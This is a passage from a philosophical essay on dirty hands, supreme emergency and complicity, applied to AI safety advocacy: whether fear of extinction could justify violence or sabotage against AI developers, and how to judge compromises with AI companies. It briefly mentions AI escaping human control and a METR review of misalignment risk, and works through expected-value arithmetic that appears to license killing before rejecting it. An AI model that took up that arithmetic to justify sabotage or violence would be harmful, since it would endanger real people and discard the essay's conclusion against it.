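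This answer removes the logical problem but leaves less of a paradox. W. D. Ross, a Scottish philosopher, had already argued that duties can conflict and that one should then follow the weightier duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that, on his view, someone who has weighed the duties conscientiously may feel regret but has done no wrong. So the real disagreement is over whether the prisoner has a complaint against a politician who made the right decision. Ross and Nielsen would say no, and Eggert and Walzer would say yes.

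### What is left over

Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason for saying yes. When you discover that one of two conflicting beliefs is false, you stop holding it, as when you think a train leaves at six and then read on the timetable that it leaves at seven. But you can still have a desire after acting against it. If you miss a friend's wedding to sit with your dying father, you still want to have been at the wedding. Williams thought that moral claims are more like desires in this respect, as de Wijze explains. A duty can keep its force even when another outweighs it, and what is left of it is the moral remainder.

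Not every broken obligation leaves a remainder. De Wijze contrasts a parent who breaks a promise to take a child to the park, because someone has fallen ill, with a police chief who threatens torture to save a child. The parent can make up for it next week with another walk and an ice cream, but the police chief has violated something that nothing can replace. De Wijze takes this distinction from the philosopher Lisa Tessman, who thinks some moral requirements cannot be traded against anything else and so stay in force even when we must break them.

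Eggert suggests that, in practice, the remainder may be a duty to offer the victim an apology, repair or compensation. A duty to compensate does little by itself to show that the victim was wronged. If firefighters pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, the city may owe the owner a new one even though nobody has wronged her. Nielsen could likewise agree to pay the tortured prisoner and still deny that anyone did wrong. But the prisoner, unlike the owner of the house, could also reasonably want someone to admit that he had a right not to be treated like that. This is good evidence for a remainder, though it will not convince anyone who thinks an explanation would be enough.

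De Wijze also relies on the emotions of people who have made such choices. He calls the fitting emotion "tragic remorse", which is stronger than regret but includes the recognition that the act was justified, and he treats it as evidence that the wrong was real. Eggert is more cautious because emotions can be mistaken, and she seems right. Nielsen can answer any argument from guilty feelings much more easily than he can answer the prisoner's complaint.

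### Hare's two levels

Hare tries to explain the guilt without admitting that the act was wrong. In everyday life, he says, we follow simple principles we learned as children, such as that lying is wrong. When they conflict, we can move to a higher level of thinking and work out which act is best. The conflict exists only at the lower level. But it is useful for people to value the rules more than pure calculation would justify, because people who calculate every time make mistakes and cheat in their own favour. A good person will therefore feel guilty after breaking a rule, even when he has worked out at the higher level that breaking it was best, and if he didn't, Hare says, "he would not be such a good man."

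This accounts for both the candidate's scruples and the politician's remorse. Walzer objects that someone who becomes convinced that his guilt is merely useful, and that he did nothing wrong, will probably stop feeling it. Hare's account is therefore useful only as long as politicians don't believe it. Hare's account also implies that innocent people should suffer, whereas if they are innocent we should try to comfort them.

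Walzer illustrates the point with a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. A soldier who believes the execution is just may still feel guilty, and it is good if the trick helps him. But if a soldier believes the victim is innocent, takes part for some overriding political reason, and is comforted by the possibility of a blank, he can't have taken his own belief seriously.

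Walzer also considers how people defend themselves. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he justifies his cruelty by the kindness it will bring, but he still admits to being cruel. If moral rules were only guidelines, he could have said that he wasn't being cruel.

None of this refutes Hare. A theory can be true even if it would be harmful for politicians to believe it, and people may talk like Hamlet only because of how their parents raised them. But Walzer does show that a person with a conscience can't use Hare's account to understand his own guilt while he is feeling it. Hare would not have minded this much, but Walzer considers it a serious failing because he thinks philosophers should learn from ordinary moral experience before they explain it away.

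### The act is simply forbidden

The absolutist agrees with Walzer that torture is always wrong and concludes that the politician should not have ordered it. On this view he committed a crime for understandable reasons, and there is no paradox. Walzer replies that a politician who refuses may fail in the duties of his office, and that we would not want to be governed by people who always refuse. In an interview decades later, he said that a politician who refuses keeps his hands clean, even though he lets down the people he should protect. Nick and de Wijze report that Christina Nick disagrees, because she thinks a politician in that position violates an important value whatever he does. Walzer's view is easier to defend, because if failing to stop a bomb dirtied the hands as much as ordering torture, little would remain of the idea that moral constraints limit what a person may do.

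The absolutist's best argument is that officials often make such decisions badly in practice. Even Walzer remarks that politicians usually calculate so badly that they demonstrate the virtues of absolutism. In his example, the prisoner probably knows where the bombs are, and Walzer leaves the reader to assume that he will tell the truth in time and that nothing else would work. Officials rarely know all this. Daschner sincerely believed he could still save the boy, but he was wrong. The philosopher Henry Shue once allowed that torture might be permissible in an extreme case. He later dismissed such stories as "dreamland", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and came to oppose torture without exception in practice.

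One can accept this about torture and still think that Walzer is right about lesser wrongs. It is easier to describe a realistic case in which a politician should break a promise than one in which he should order torture. But the lesser the wrong, the easier it is to say that the good result outweighs it and that no wrong remains. The idea of dirty hands is most convincing between these extremes, where the wrong is grave enough to leave a victim with a complaint and the facts are clear enough to act on.

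### What does not count as dirty hands

People often call politicians dirty when they mean corrupt. If the candidate buys the ward boss's support because he wants the salary and the big office, he has done wrong, and there is no paradox. But real motives are usually mixed. Walzer says politicians cannot serve us without serving themselves, since success brings them power and glory. So the candidate's personal gain does not by itself make the deal corrupt. We have to ask whether the public good would justify the deal if he gained nothing from it.

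Some deals are unpleasant but innocent. In *Politics and Moral Character*, Williams argues that the question of what sort of people we want as politicians is different from the question of how they should answer the moral problems they meet, partly because some right answers involve very disagreeable acts. He separates disagreeable acts from criminal ones, which he discusses under the heading of violence. His long list of disagreeable acts runs from special pleading to "coercion up to blackmail". Much of it is less bad than it sounds, as with a minister who got his post through a coalition bargain. Regret is a poor guide to whether an act was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of parents who regret having to punish a child by taking away privileges, although doing so is not immoral at all.

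In a moral dilemma, as that entry uses the term, morality counts equally against both options. Suppose a doctor has promised the last dose of a drug to two patients who need it equally. Whichever patient she chooses, she breaks her promise to the other, and she has no reason to prefer either. A politician with dirty hands does have a better option, but taking it involves doing wrong. De Wijze calls both situations dilemmas because he uses the word for any serious conflict between duties, so the difference is mostly one of vocabulary.

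Other people can also turn good work to harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein says that aid agencies like those in the Congo's refugee camps have "spattered hands", because others do the wrong. The agencies do no wrong in feeding hungry people, and they do not intend the fighting that the food helps to prolong. Their hands would become dirty in Walzer's sense if, say, they secretly bought rifles for a faction in return for access to the camp.

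### A four-part test

Walzer gives no checklist for dirty hands, but De Wijze lists three conditions: the person faces a genuine conflict of duties, violates some moral value whatever he decides, and commits a definite moral crime against persons, principles or values. These conditions apply to private life as well as politics, and they barely address how much good the act must do or what else the person should have tried. For people who claim to act for the public, one can build a more demanding test from Walzer's two cases and the objections to them. Under this test, a person has dirty hands if he deliberately broke a serious moral constraint, did so for a weighty public good, had no acceptable alternative, and left a moral remainder.

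A constraint is serious if breaking it normally wrongs someone gravely, as cheating, betrayal and violence do. A person breaks it deliberately if he chooses the breach as his means, which excludes the aid agencies. Ordering torture qualifies, and so does the deal with the ward boss, though it is less grave. The candidate trades away public contracts that builders should win on merit, and he hides the deal from voters who trust him.

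A public good is weighty if losing it would seriously harm people other than the person who acts, and if that harm is much worse than the wrong he commits. The lives of everyone in the apartment buildings meet this standard. Winning an election might, depending on what the candidate's opponent would do in office. The deal could be worth making if the opponent would start a war, but if he would only run the schools slightly worse, the candidate is doing wrong with good intentions. The candidate is also badly placed to judge, because winning would help his career too, and he will have trouble separating that from the public good.

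An alternative is acceptable if it would secure enough of the good with a lesser wrong, or if the public could bear to lose the good. The politician might be able to evacuate the buildings or offer the prisoner a deal, and torture must have a fair chance of working before he can call it necessary. The candidate has more options, since he could expose the ward boss, campaign for the same votes himself, or lose and run again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that anyone who pleads necessity must also try to change the circumstances that forced the choice, so that it does not recur. The politician is negotiating to end the war that led to the bombs. The candidate, once elected, could take school contracts out of the ward bosses' control. If he makes the same deal four years later, his plea of necessity is much weaker.

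The remainder is a claim that someone still has against a person who has committed a justified breach. It does not depend on that person's feelings, so a politician who orders torture and feels no guilt has dirty hands too, though Walzer would think worse of him. Readers convinced by Nielsen can drop this part and use the other three to identify the lesser evil. For other readers, the prisoner can demand medical care, an apology and an inquiry into the order. The candidate owes something to the honest builder who lost the contract, and to the supporters who thought they were voting for a man who didn't make deals. He can't make amends to any of them without telling them what he did, and he would then probably lose the office he made the deal to win.

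## Supreme emergency: whether the threat of extinction loosens moral rules

Walzer's first examples of dirty hands involve one election and a few apartment buildings. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) later considers a far worse act with far more at stake, the deliberate killing of civilians to stop Nazi Germany. He calls the situation that might permit it a supreme emergency, a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill. An AI safety advocate who fears human extinction seems to have even more at stake than Churchill did, so if Walzer is right, she might be permitted to do terrible things.

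### Near and horrifying

For Walzer, a supreme emergency exists only when a danger is both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. A country that would lose only a province or have to pay an indemnity must accept defeat rather than massacre civilians, even though generals call their situation desperate whenever they are about to lose. A horrifying danger that is still far off leaves time for other means. Walzer thinks a Nazi victory would have been "immeasurably awful", and that it was close enough from the summer of 1940, after the fall of France, until the summer of 1942.

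During those two years, bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, and they could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that of the planes that reached their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The air force therefore had to either aim at cities or give up the offensive. In late 1940 commanders ordered crews to aim at city centres, and by early 1942 at residential districts instead of factories. British bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer describes the decision as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an evil too great to measure. He declines to put probabilities on it, but says the case for bombing was stronger the more certain a German victory looked without it. The leaders also had to study the question, take the best advice available and look for alternatives.

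Most of the bombing fails this standard. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that the Russian war effort and the arrival of the Americans had opened other ways to win, yet the raids grew heavier until 1945. Most of the victims died after the emergency had passed. Walzer also rejects Churchill's original use of the phrase, in 1939, when there had been little fighting in the west. Churchill wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of ore. Britain laid the mines in April 1940. The Germans, who had known of the plan for months, invaded Norway the next day and kept their ore supply for the rest of the war.

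In *Emergency Ethics*, a later essay, Walzer says that rights set the limits in normal times and that a "utilitarianism of extremity" takes over when our deepest values are radically at risk. The limits never disappear, so a leader who breaks them is still guilty. He compares the conviction a leader needs to that of a jury in a capital case, which looks for overwhelming certainty, not a 51 percent probability. He also warns against leaders who are "too easily overwhelmed".

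The same essay restricts dirty hands to the threat of "communal death", which would exclude both the ward boss and the hidden bombs. But according to Nick and de Wijze, he agreed in an interview with de Wijze that the threshold must be lower in peacetime than in war. A lower threshold is more plausible, since nobody thinks a minister may break a promise only when her nation is about to die. To defend a lie or a shabby bargain, advocates can therefore rely on the four-part test. They need a supreme emergency only for something much worse, such as violence.

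### Coady's objections

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands, thinks Walzer conflates the death of everyone in a community with the end of its way of life. A foreign occupation may take away people's freedom of speech and make them second-class citizens, but they usually survive it, adapt and sometimes flourish. Coady doubts that preventing such an occupation could justify slaughtering innocent people.

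Coady also asks why political communities should have this privilege when families and individuals don't. Walzer admits that he can't fully account for the difference, but suggests that we can live in a world where people are sometimes murdered, whereas a world where whole peoples are massacred is "literally unbearable". Coady replies that a murder is unbearable to the victim's family, and that a mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp could plead necessity as well as any statesman.

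A third objection, which Bertram (2005) attributes to Coady in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, is that Walzer lets governments invoke the exception under great uncertainty but is strict with everyone else. When terrorists say they have no alternative, Walzer calls it a pretence. He later conceded that a group without a state might qualify, but only if it faced genocide. Coady points out that a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British. Bertram and Coady would both deny the exception to everyone, including governments.

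Coady also finds the idea "too elastic", because it depends so much on what frightened people believe. He argues that Walzer judges the decision of 1940 in light of the extermination camps, which the British cabinet did not know about. Lowy replies in *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer* that the signs were plain by then. The Nazis had stripped Jews of citizenship, and newspapers around the world had reported the burning of synagogues in November 1938. Lowy's reply is convincing about the Nazis. It also suggests a sensible requirement for other cases, that people who claim an emergency should be able to point to something that has already happened.

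Some philosophers would keep an exception but narrow it. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, holds that deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong, and that only a moral disaster could justify it. Others think no such exception is compatible with Walzer's belief in rights. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that Walzer ends up with the utilitarianism he denounces elsewhere.

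### Why extinction might qualify

The best argument for extending Walzer's exception to AI starts from his own ranking of disasters. He writes that the loss of a community is greater than any we can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself". A defeated nation usually has survivors, and even after a genocide other peoples are left to remember the dead and punish the killers. Extinction would leave nobody and would prevent all future lives. If leaders may kill civilians to save one nation, it is hard to see why they may not do the same to save all of them.

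Two of Coady's objections lose their force when the threat is extinction, which ends lives as well as ways of life and threatens families and individuals as well as states. But AI could also escape human control without killing anyone. People might live in comfort under systems they can't overrule, and Coady's distinction between lives and ways of life would then count heavily against killing to prevent that outcome.

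Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, thinks Walzer's reasoning would cover threats that nobody intends, since a plague can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. Sandin imagines a poor farming people who live so close to their pigs and ducks that a new flu virus is emerging among them, which will nearly wipe out our community. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. The only way to stop the virus is to do something to them that is normally forbidden, such as forcing them to take drugs that sometimes kill. The staff of AI companies resemble the farmers in that they intend no harm, although they have heard the warnings.

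Sandin nevertheless doubts that the reasoning is sound, with or without an enemy. Walzer permits whatever is necessary as long as it does not cause a worse disaster, and people in the middle of an emergency are badly placed to judge whether it will. The builders of the first atomic bomb had to work out whether it might set off a chain reaction through the atmosphere. They concluded that it would not, but Sandin asks what would have happened if they had been wrong.

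Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether our enemies could invoke the exception too. The head of an AI company might sincerely believe that a hostile state will enslave his country unless he builds superintelligence first, and conclude that he may lie to regulators and skip the safety tests. An advocate who invokes the exception herself has to explain why he may not, and her explanation must depend on evidence, because he is just as frightened as she is.

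### How near the danger is

Few experts are as certain about the threat from AI as a juror must be about guilt. One exception is Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%. Bengio's estimate of 20% is alarming but far too low to convict a defendant. Walzer's own example was uncertain too, since nobody in 1940 could know that Britain would lose without the bombing. But the British knew that their enemy existed, what it wanted and what it had already done to Poland and France, whereas experts disagree about whether an AI that threatens humanity will ever exist.

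A late 2026 review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of how close the danger was by then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was to agree, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR therefore did not find a catastrophe imminent, but the limits on capabilities that it mainly relied on may not last.

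METR's November publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), shows how fast those limits were receding. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, this was about an hour in March 2025. In November, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would need fewer than three more doublings, or just under ten months, to handle a month of work (roughly 170 hours). A model that can do a month of programming may have no disposition to seize power and may do exactly what its users ask. But neither advocates nor their critics can still assume that they have decades.

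An advocate might reply that Walzer's first condition, that the danger be close, is the wrong one for AI, because closeness matters only when a distant danger would leave time for gentler means. If nobody can switch off a system once it has escaped control, the last chance to act may come months or years before anyone is hurt, and we should judge how close the danger is by that moment. This is her strongest reply, and it shows that the date of the disaster is not what matters most. But governments use the same reasoning to justify preventive war. In a preface written after the invasion of Iraq, Walzer insists that we respond to the evil that regimes are doing, not to what they are capable of doing. He thought that inspections and an embargo had already made Iraq harmless, so the war was unnecessary. A last chance to act is much harder to recognise than an advancing army, and frightened people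 will too often believe they are facing one.

Walzer describes a similar case, that of the physicists who urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb. Many were refugees, and they were afraid that Hitler would get one first. In November 1944 it turned out that German scientists had made little progress. That ended the physicists' emergency, but the programme continued, and by then other people controlled the bomb. Einstein said that if he had known, he would "never have lifted a finger". The physicists had good reasons for their fear and broke no moral constraint by acting on it. Someone who committed a crime because of a similar forecast would have a weaker defence than they had if the forecast proved wrong.

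### What one in a million would permit

An advocate might ignore how near and certain the threat is and consider only expected lives. With eight billion people alive, an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation. Suppose she is a threshold deontologist who would kill an innocent person only to save more than a thousand others. The killing meets her threshold if it lowers the chance of extinction by just over one in eight million. If she raises the threshold to a million lives, a reduction of just over one in 8,000 is enough. No study can detect an effect that small, so nobody could prove to her that she had not reached the threshold.

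She can't be sure of the direction of the effect either. Say she thinks an act of sabotage has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by two in a million, and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount because of the backlash. The act then saves 320 lives in expectation (0.02 × 0.000002 × 8,000,000,000). If the odds are the other way round, it loses 320. The case for the crime rests on a difference of two percentage points in a guess. Walzer complains in *Emergency Ethics* that utilitarians find it too easy to "juggle the figures", and that they commonly exaggerate their own benefits and understate the harm to others. She could easily do this without noticing.

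A stricter rule would add Walzer's demand for certainty. It might require a 90% chance that the disaster will happen if nobody acts, and at least an even chance that the act will prevent it. The act would then have to lower the risk by at least 45 percentage points, which is 450,000 times as much as one in a million. But if the chance of extinction were 20% and one serious wrong would certainly remove it, this rule would forbid the wrong, even though the expected loss is 1.6 billion lives. Most people who are not absolutists would probably want someone to commit it.

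What makes that case persuasive is that the act is sure to work and nothing else will. This suggests that an advocate needs to be more certain about the act than about the danger. The harm to the victim is definite, and it can't be justified by a benefit that may never arrive. The philosopher Brian Orend reaches a similar result with five rules for supreme emergencies, which Sandin sets out:

- the measures must be a last resort
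- those who take them must declare them publicly
- they must appeal to the international community for help
- they must really be aiming at survival
- the measures must have a reasonable probability of success

Orend presents these as practical advice for people who will fight for their lives whether or not morality permits it. Sandin objects that people facing destruction would take any chance, however slim. He thinks the last rule makes sense only as a moral rule, because we may not expose the farmers to great risks in order to reduce our own very slightly. A killing that offers one chance in a million is wrong for the same reason.

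### When one person's mistake is enough

People can make mistakes in applying even a good rule. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members share an aim and can each take some drastic step alone. Each member judges independently whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, most of them may see this, but the step still happens if the most optimistic member decides to take it. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong.

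Suppose ten people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a drastic act necessary. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Greater care doesn't solve the problem if the number of people also grows. With a thousand people who each have a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one goes ahead is still about 63%.

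Advocates are not independent, because they read the same papers and talk to the same friends. This reduces the chance that any of them goes ahead. If all ten always agreed, the chance would fall to 10%, but whenever one of them was wrong, the others would be too, and nobody in the group would talk him out of acting.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people who could each act alone give weight to one another's judgement, by talking it over or by deferring to the group or to an institution. Orend's demand for a public declaration would have a similar effect. Someone who has to hide a plan from colleagues who share his fears has good evidence that they would think it wrong, and he should count that as evidence against the plan. The unilateralist's curse also affects AI developers. If ten companies each judge whether a new system is safe enough to release, the least cautious of them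 decides for everyone. This is a strong argument for regulation, and it applies equally to a safety-minded group planning a decisive act of its own.

### Violence over AI

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The police accused a Texan, Daniel Moreno-Gama. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they were also looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel and might have been an accomplice. When he appeared in court on 8 July, the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet decided whether he did it, or why.

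Within days, the policy researcher Conor McGlynn wrote in Compact that there had been two apparent attempts on Altman's life that weekend. He was not surprised that some people had responded violently to talk of human extinction, although the groups that warn of it had until then built think tanks rather than "militant cells". Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrances of AI companies, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful models, are the best-known protest groups, and both publicly commit themselves to non-violence.

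They can defend that commitment without denying that AI might kill everyone. Violence against AI developers is not a last resort while their opponents can still publish, sue, strike, lobby and vote. These methods are slow and may fail, but nobody who fears AI is in the position of Walzer's British leaders, who had no way to reach Germany except bombing.

The prospect of success is even worse. If an attacker killed the head of an AI company, the company would appoint another. Its models, computers and investors would remain, as would its competitors in other countries. The attack would probably make the companies more secretive and the public less willing to listen to warnings. An advocate would have to believe, without evidence, that the good effects outweigh all this, and the arithmetic above shows how easily she could persuade herself that they do.

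Walzer allows individuals to attack their attackers, but self-defence is a poor justification for killing an AI executive. It justifies force that stops an attack, and killing an executive, unlike shooting a gunman, leaves his colleagues to continue the work. Someone might call him an attacker rather than an innocent civilian because he is building a machine that may kill everyone, but this assumes that he is wrong about the danger and ought to know it, which experts dispute. A fire at his home would also endanger family and neighbours who have no part in the work.

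Another defence of violence depends less on results. McGlynn cites Frantz Fanon's argument that violence freed colonised people from passivity, and can see why it would attract those who feel powerless against AI, but he prefers Hannah Arendt's reply. She held that power comes from people acting together, that they turn to violence when they can't, and that its most probable result is "a more violent world". Arendt allowed for one exception. Robot soldiers would let one man destroy whomever he pleased, and power would no longer depend on the cooperation of others. An advocate who expects AI to bring this about has reason to hurry, but should use the time to organise people while their cooperation still matters.

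Someone who accepts Walzer's exception in theory can therefore still support an absolute ban on violence in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Bob Brecher, who reaches an absolute condemnation of torture from purely consequentialist premises. A similar argument can be made against violence in AI safety advocacy. If a movement tells its members to use violence only in a true emergency, each of them has to judge when that is, and among thousands of frightened people some will decide that the emergency has arrived.

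## Compromise and complicity: bargaining with, and working for, AI companies

Few AI safety advocates will ever consider violence, but many have to decide whether to accept a weaker law than they wanted, or a job at a company they think reckless. Settling for less may simply be sensible, but an advocate who also helps the other side do something wrong carries some of the blame, even if she disapproves of it and had no better choice.

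### Three kinds of compromise

*Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (Hall 2022) describes compromise as a peaceful way to settle a dispute, with each side giving something up while still thinking its original position was better. Someone who comes to agree with her opponent hasn't compromised, because she no longer thinks she has lost anything.

The mildest kind of compromise splits the difference. A senator wants AI companies to report accidents within ten days, the companies want twenty, and they settle on fifteen. The philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), thinks this hardly counts as a compromise, since nobody who buys a pair of shoes claims to have compromised with the seller over the price. A fuller compromise breaks a deadlock, and each side may also recognise the other as a legitimate party to the talks. That recognition can be harder to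 give than any concession, as when a government negotiates with a group it has called terrorist. Protesters who believe nobody has the right to build superintelligence could therefore object to negotiating with an AI company even if it accepted all their terms, because negotiating concedes that the company has a say.

Some philosophers regard it as a betrayal to yield on a principle by accepting terms that conflict with what one believes people are owed. Hall thinks they confuse a person's deepest principles with the rules she agrees to live under, a distinction he takes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. An advocate who believes that nobody may endanger others without their consent can keep that belief while voting for a law that only makes companies publish their safety plans. Hall still thinks that compromise often dirties a politician's hands, because she has to meet the ethical demands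 of good compromise-making and also fight hard for the people she represents. She can rarely do both fully, so somebody ends up with a justified complaint about how she negotiated. Many AI safety advocates represent nobody in this sense, but the director of a campaign group does if volunteers gave it money and time to fight for a particular bill.

Margalit defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation, and says we must avoid such agreements "come what may". The United States Constitution was rotten because its terms accepted slavery and required the return of people who had escaped. The Munich agreement of 1938 was rotten mainly because Hitler signed it, and Margalit thinks any pact with him was a pact with an evil that aimed to destroy morality itself. He says a rotten compromise usually harms a third party,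 as Munich harmed the Czechs, who lost territory without being allowed to take part. He calls lesser bad bargains shabby, and thinks people may sometimes make them, especially for the sake of peace. The ban on rotten compromises is less absolute than it sounds, since Margalit finds compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than compromise with Hitler's, as a reviewer in Commonweal notes.

This definition doesn't fit the main fear about AI very well. A company that builds a dangerous system out of overconfidence may kill everyone without being cruel or wanting to humiliate anyone. So most bargains with such a company would be shabby at worst, however great the danger. A contract to help a dictator find and punish dissidents could be rotten even if it posed no risk of extinction.

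### A weakened safety bill

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Shortly before it passed, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, weakened it after criticism from companies including Anthropic. He dropped a proposed regulatory agency and removed most of the attorney general's power to act against a careless developer before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence.

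Wiener tried again the next year with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down.

Legislators can split the difference on the size of a fine. Giving up the power to act before a disaster is closer to yielding on a principle, because the bill's supporters wanted to prevent catastrophes, and nobody can sue after an extinction. Anthropic had raised a serious objection to that power, arguing that the science was too young for the state to enforce detailed standards in advance. But neither version of the bill was rotten, and Wiener did not have dirty hands by the four-part test, because he broke no serious moral constraint by openly accepting less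 than he wanted. He would have owed his supporters something if he had promised them never to drop the enforcement powers and then traded those powers away in private.

Whether he bargained well depends on the results. The 2024 concessions didn't prevent the veto. The thinner 2025 bill, SB 53, became law, and it requires companies to publish commitments that outsiders can compare with their conduct. A foreseeable harm is that companies will cite their compliance as proof that they are safe, and that legislators will consider the subject closed. Advocates who supported SB 53 are responsible for that too, and could best answer for it by campaigning for the audits the bill left out.

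### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 Wired reported on a leaked message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The year before, it had refused Saudi money on national security grounds. Amodei conceded that the investment would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and believed that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers without access to that capital.

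This compromises a principle, as Amodei more or less admitted. It probably isn't a rotten compromise by Margalit's definition. Both states treat critics and many migrant workers harshly, but their rulers were already rich, and a minority stake in an American company does little to keep them in power. Margalit also uses the word "inhuman" sparingly. In 2009 he declined to apply it to Iran's government, though he thought that might soon change. The terms of a deal could make it rotten, because, as Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* explains, Margalit thinks a single rotten clause ruins the whole agreement. A promise to supply the investor's police with surveillance tools would be such a clause.

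Amodei could not claim that he was coerced. Margalit accepts that people under threat may have to deal even with an inhuman regime, but he means a threat that leaves them only options worse than the status quo. Nobody threatened Anthropic, though it would have fallen behind rivals that were raising money in the Gulf if it had refused to do the same. Amodei argued that a company can consistently campaign for a rule that nobody may do something and then, if the campaign fails and everyone else does it, reluctantly do it too. That is consistent, but it gives a company an excuse to drop almost any principle that its competitors reject, so the argument works only for a company that tried hard to get the rule adopted. Amodei also wrote his admission for employees, and people outside the company could judge the bargain only because someone leaked the message.

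### What makes someone complicit

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote the standard account of complicity. In a summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. This definition covers the aid agencies that Rubenstein described as having spattered hands. It excludes full partners in a wrong, whom Lepora and Goodin call co-principals and hold fully responsible, and people whose involvement had no effect, such as someone who pardons a crime long after it ended. An engineer at an AI company may therefore be complicit in what the company does, but its chief executive is not, because he is one of the people doing it.

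*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out the scheme as an equation. It combines the badness of the main wrong, the helper's responsibility (whether she acted voluntarily and knew that she was contributing and that it was wrong), the size of her contribution, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In rough form:

- blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

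A helper who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame, because the first term does not depend on shared purpose. Contribution depends on factors such as how central the help was, how close it came to the wrong, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the helper took part in the planning.

Applying the scheme to an AI company requires identifying the wrong. Exposing everyone to a serious danger that they never agreed to is a better candidate than extinction, which hasn't happened. Companies sometimes defend the danger by pointing to the cures and wealth that AI may bring. Under Margalit's test for bargains of this kind, people may choose to sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, but nobody may impose that sacrifice on them. By this standard, the benefits do not excuse imposing the danger, though someone who thinks the danger is negligible will deny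 that there is any wrong to be complicit in.

Because the scheme counts knowledge toward responsibility, it has the awkward result that a worker who fears AI is in one respect more to blame than a colleague who does the same work without that fear. A programmer who sincerely thinks extinction is science fiction doesn't know that he is contributing to a wrong, so his responsibility is low. A safety researcher who puts the chance at 20% knows what she may be helping to build. She can answer that her contribution is smaller, or that it reduces the danger, and that she doesn't share the company's purpose of beating its rivals. The last claim is harder to make if she owns stock that will rise in value when the company beats them.

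The multiplication also causes trouble when the wrong is vast. If the badness is the possible death of eight billion people, even a tiny contribution produces an enormous score, and the caterer who serves lunch at the company counts as gravely complicit. The same problem arose with the one-in-a-million reductions in risk that seemed to permit murder. The factors are more useful for comparing jobs at one company than for producing a total. They suggest, for example, that someone who designs a faster training method is more complicit than someone who tests the finished model for dangerous abilities.

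Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue, according to the abstract of *On Complicity and Compromise*, that complicity can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do if nothing else would achieve some greater good. That is close to Walzer's view of dirty hands. But by the four-part test, a complicit person's hands are dirty only if she deliberately breaks a serious moral constraint. A tester who knows that her company will advertise her work does not intend the advertising. A researcher who makes a dangerous model more powerful to gain influence over how the company uses it does intend her contribution, as a means to that influence, so her case is much closer to Walzer's example of the candidate who makes a deal with a ward boss.

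### Borrowing a company's power

Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher ask whether critics of technology should use the power of Big Tech or keep away from it, a dilemma critics face even before they join any organisation. A critic who needs an audience can get one most easily by using the companies' platforms, money or jobs, but each of these may strengthen what she is criticising. If she shares her research on harmful social media through social media, for example, more people will read it, but the platform will also sell more advertisements.

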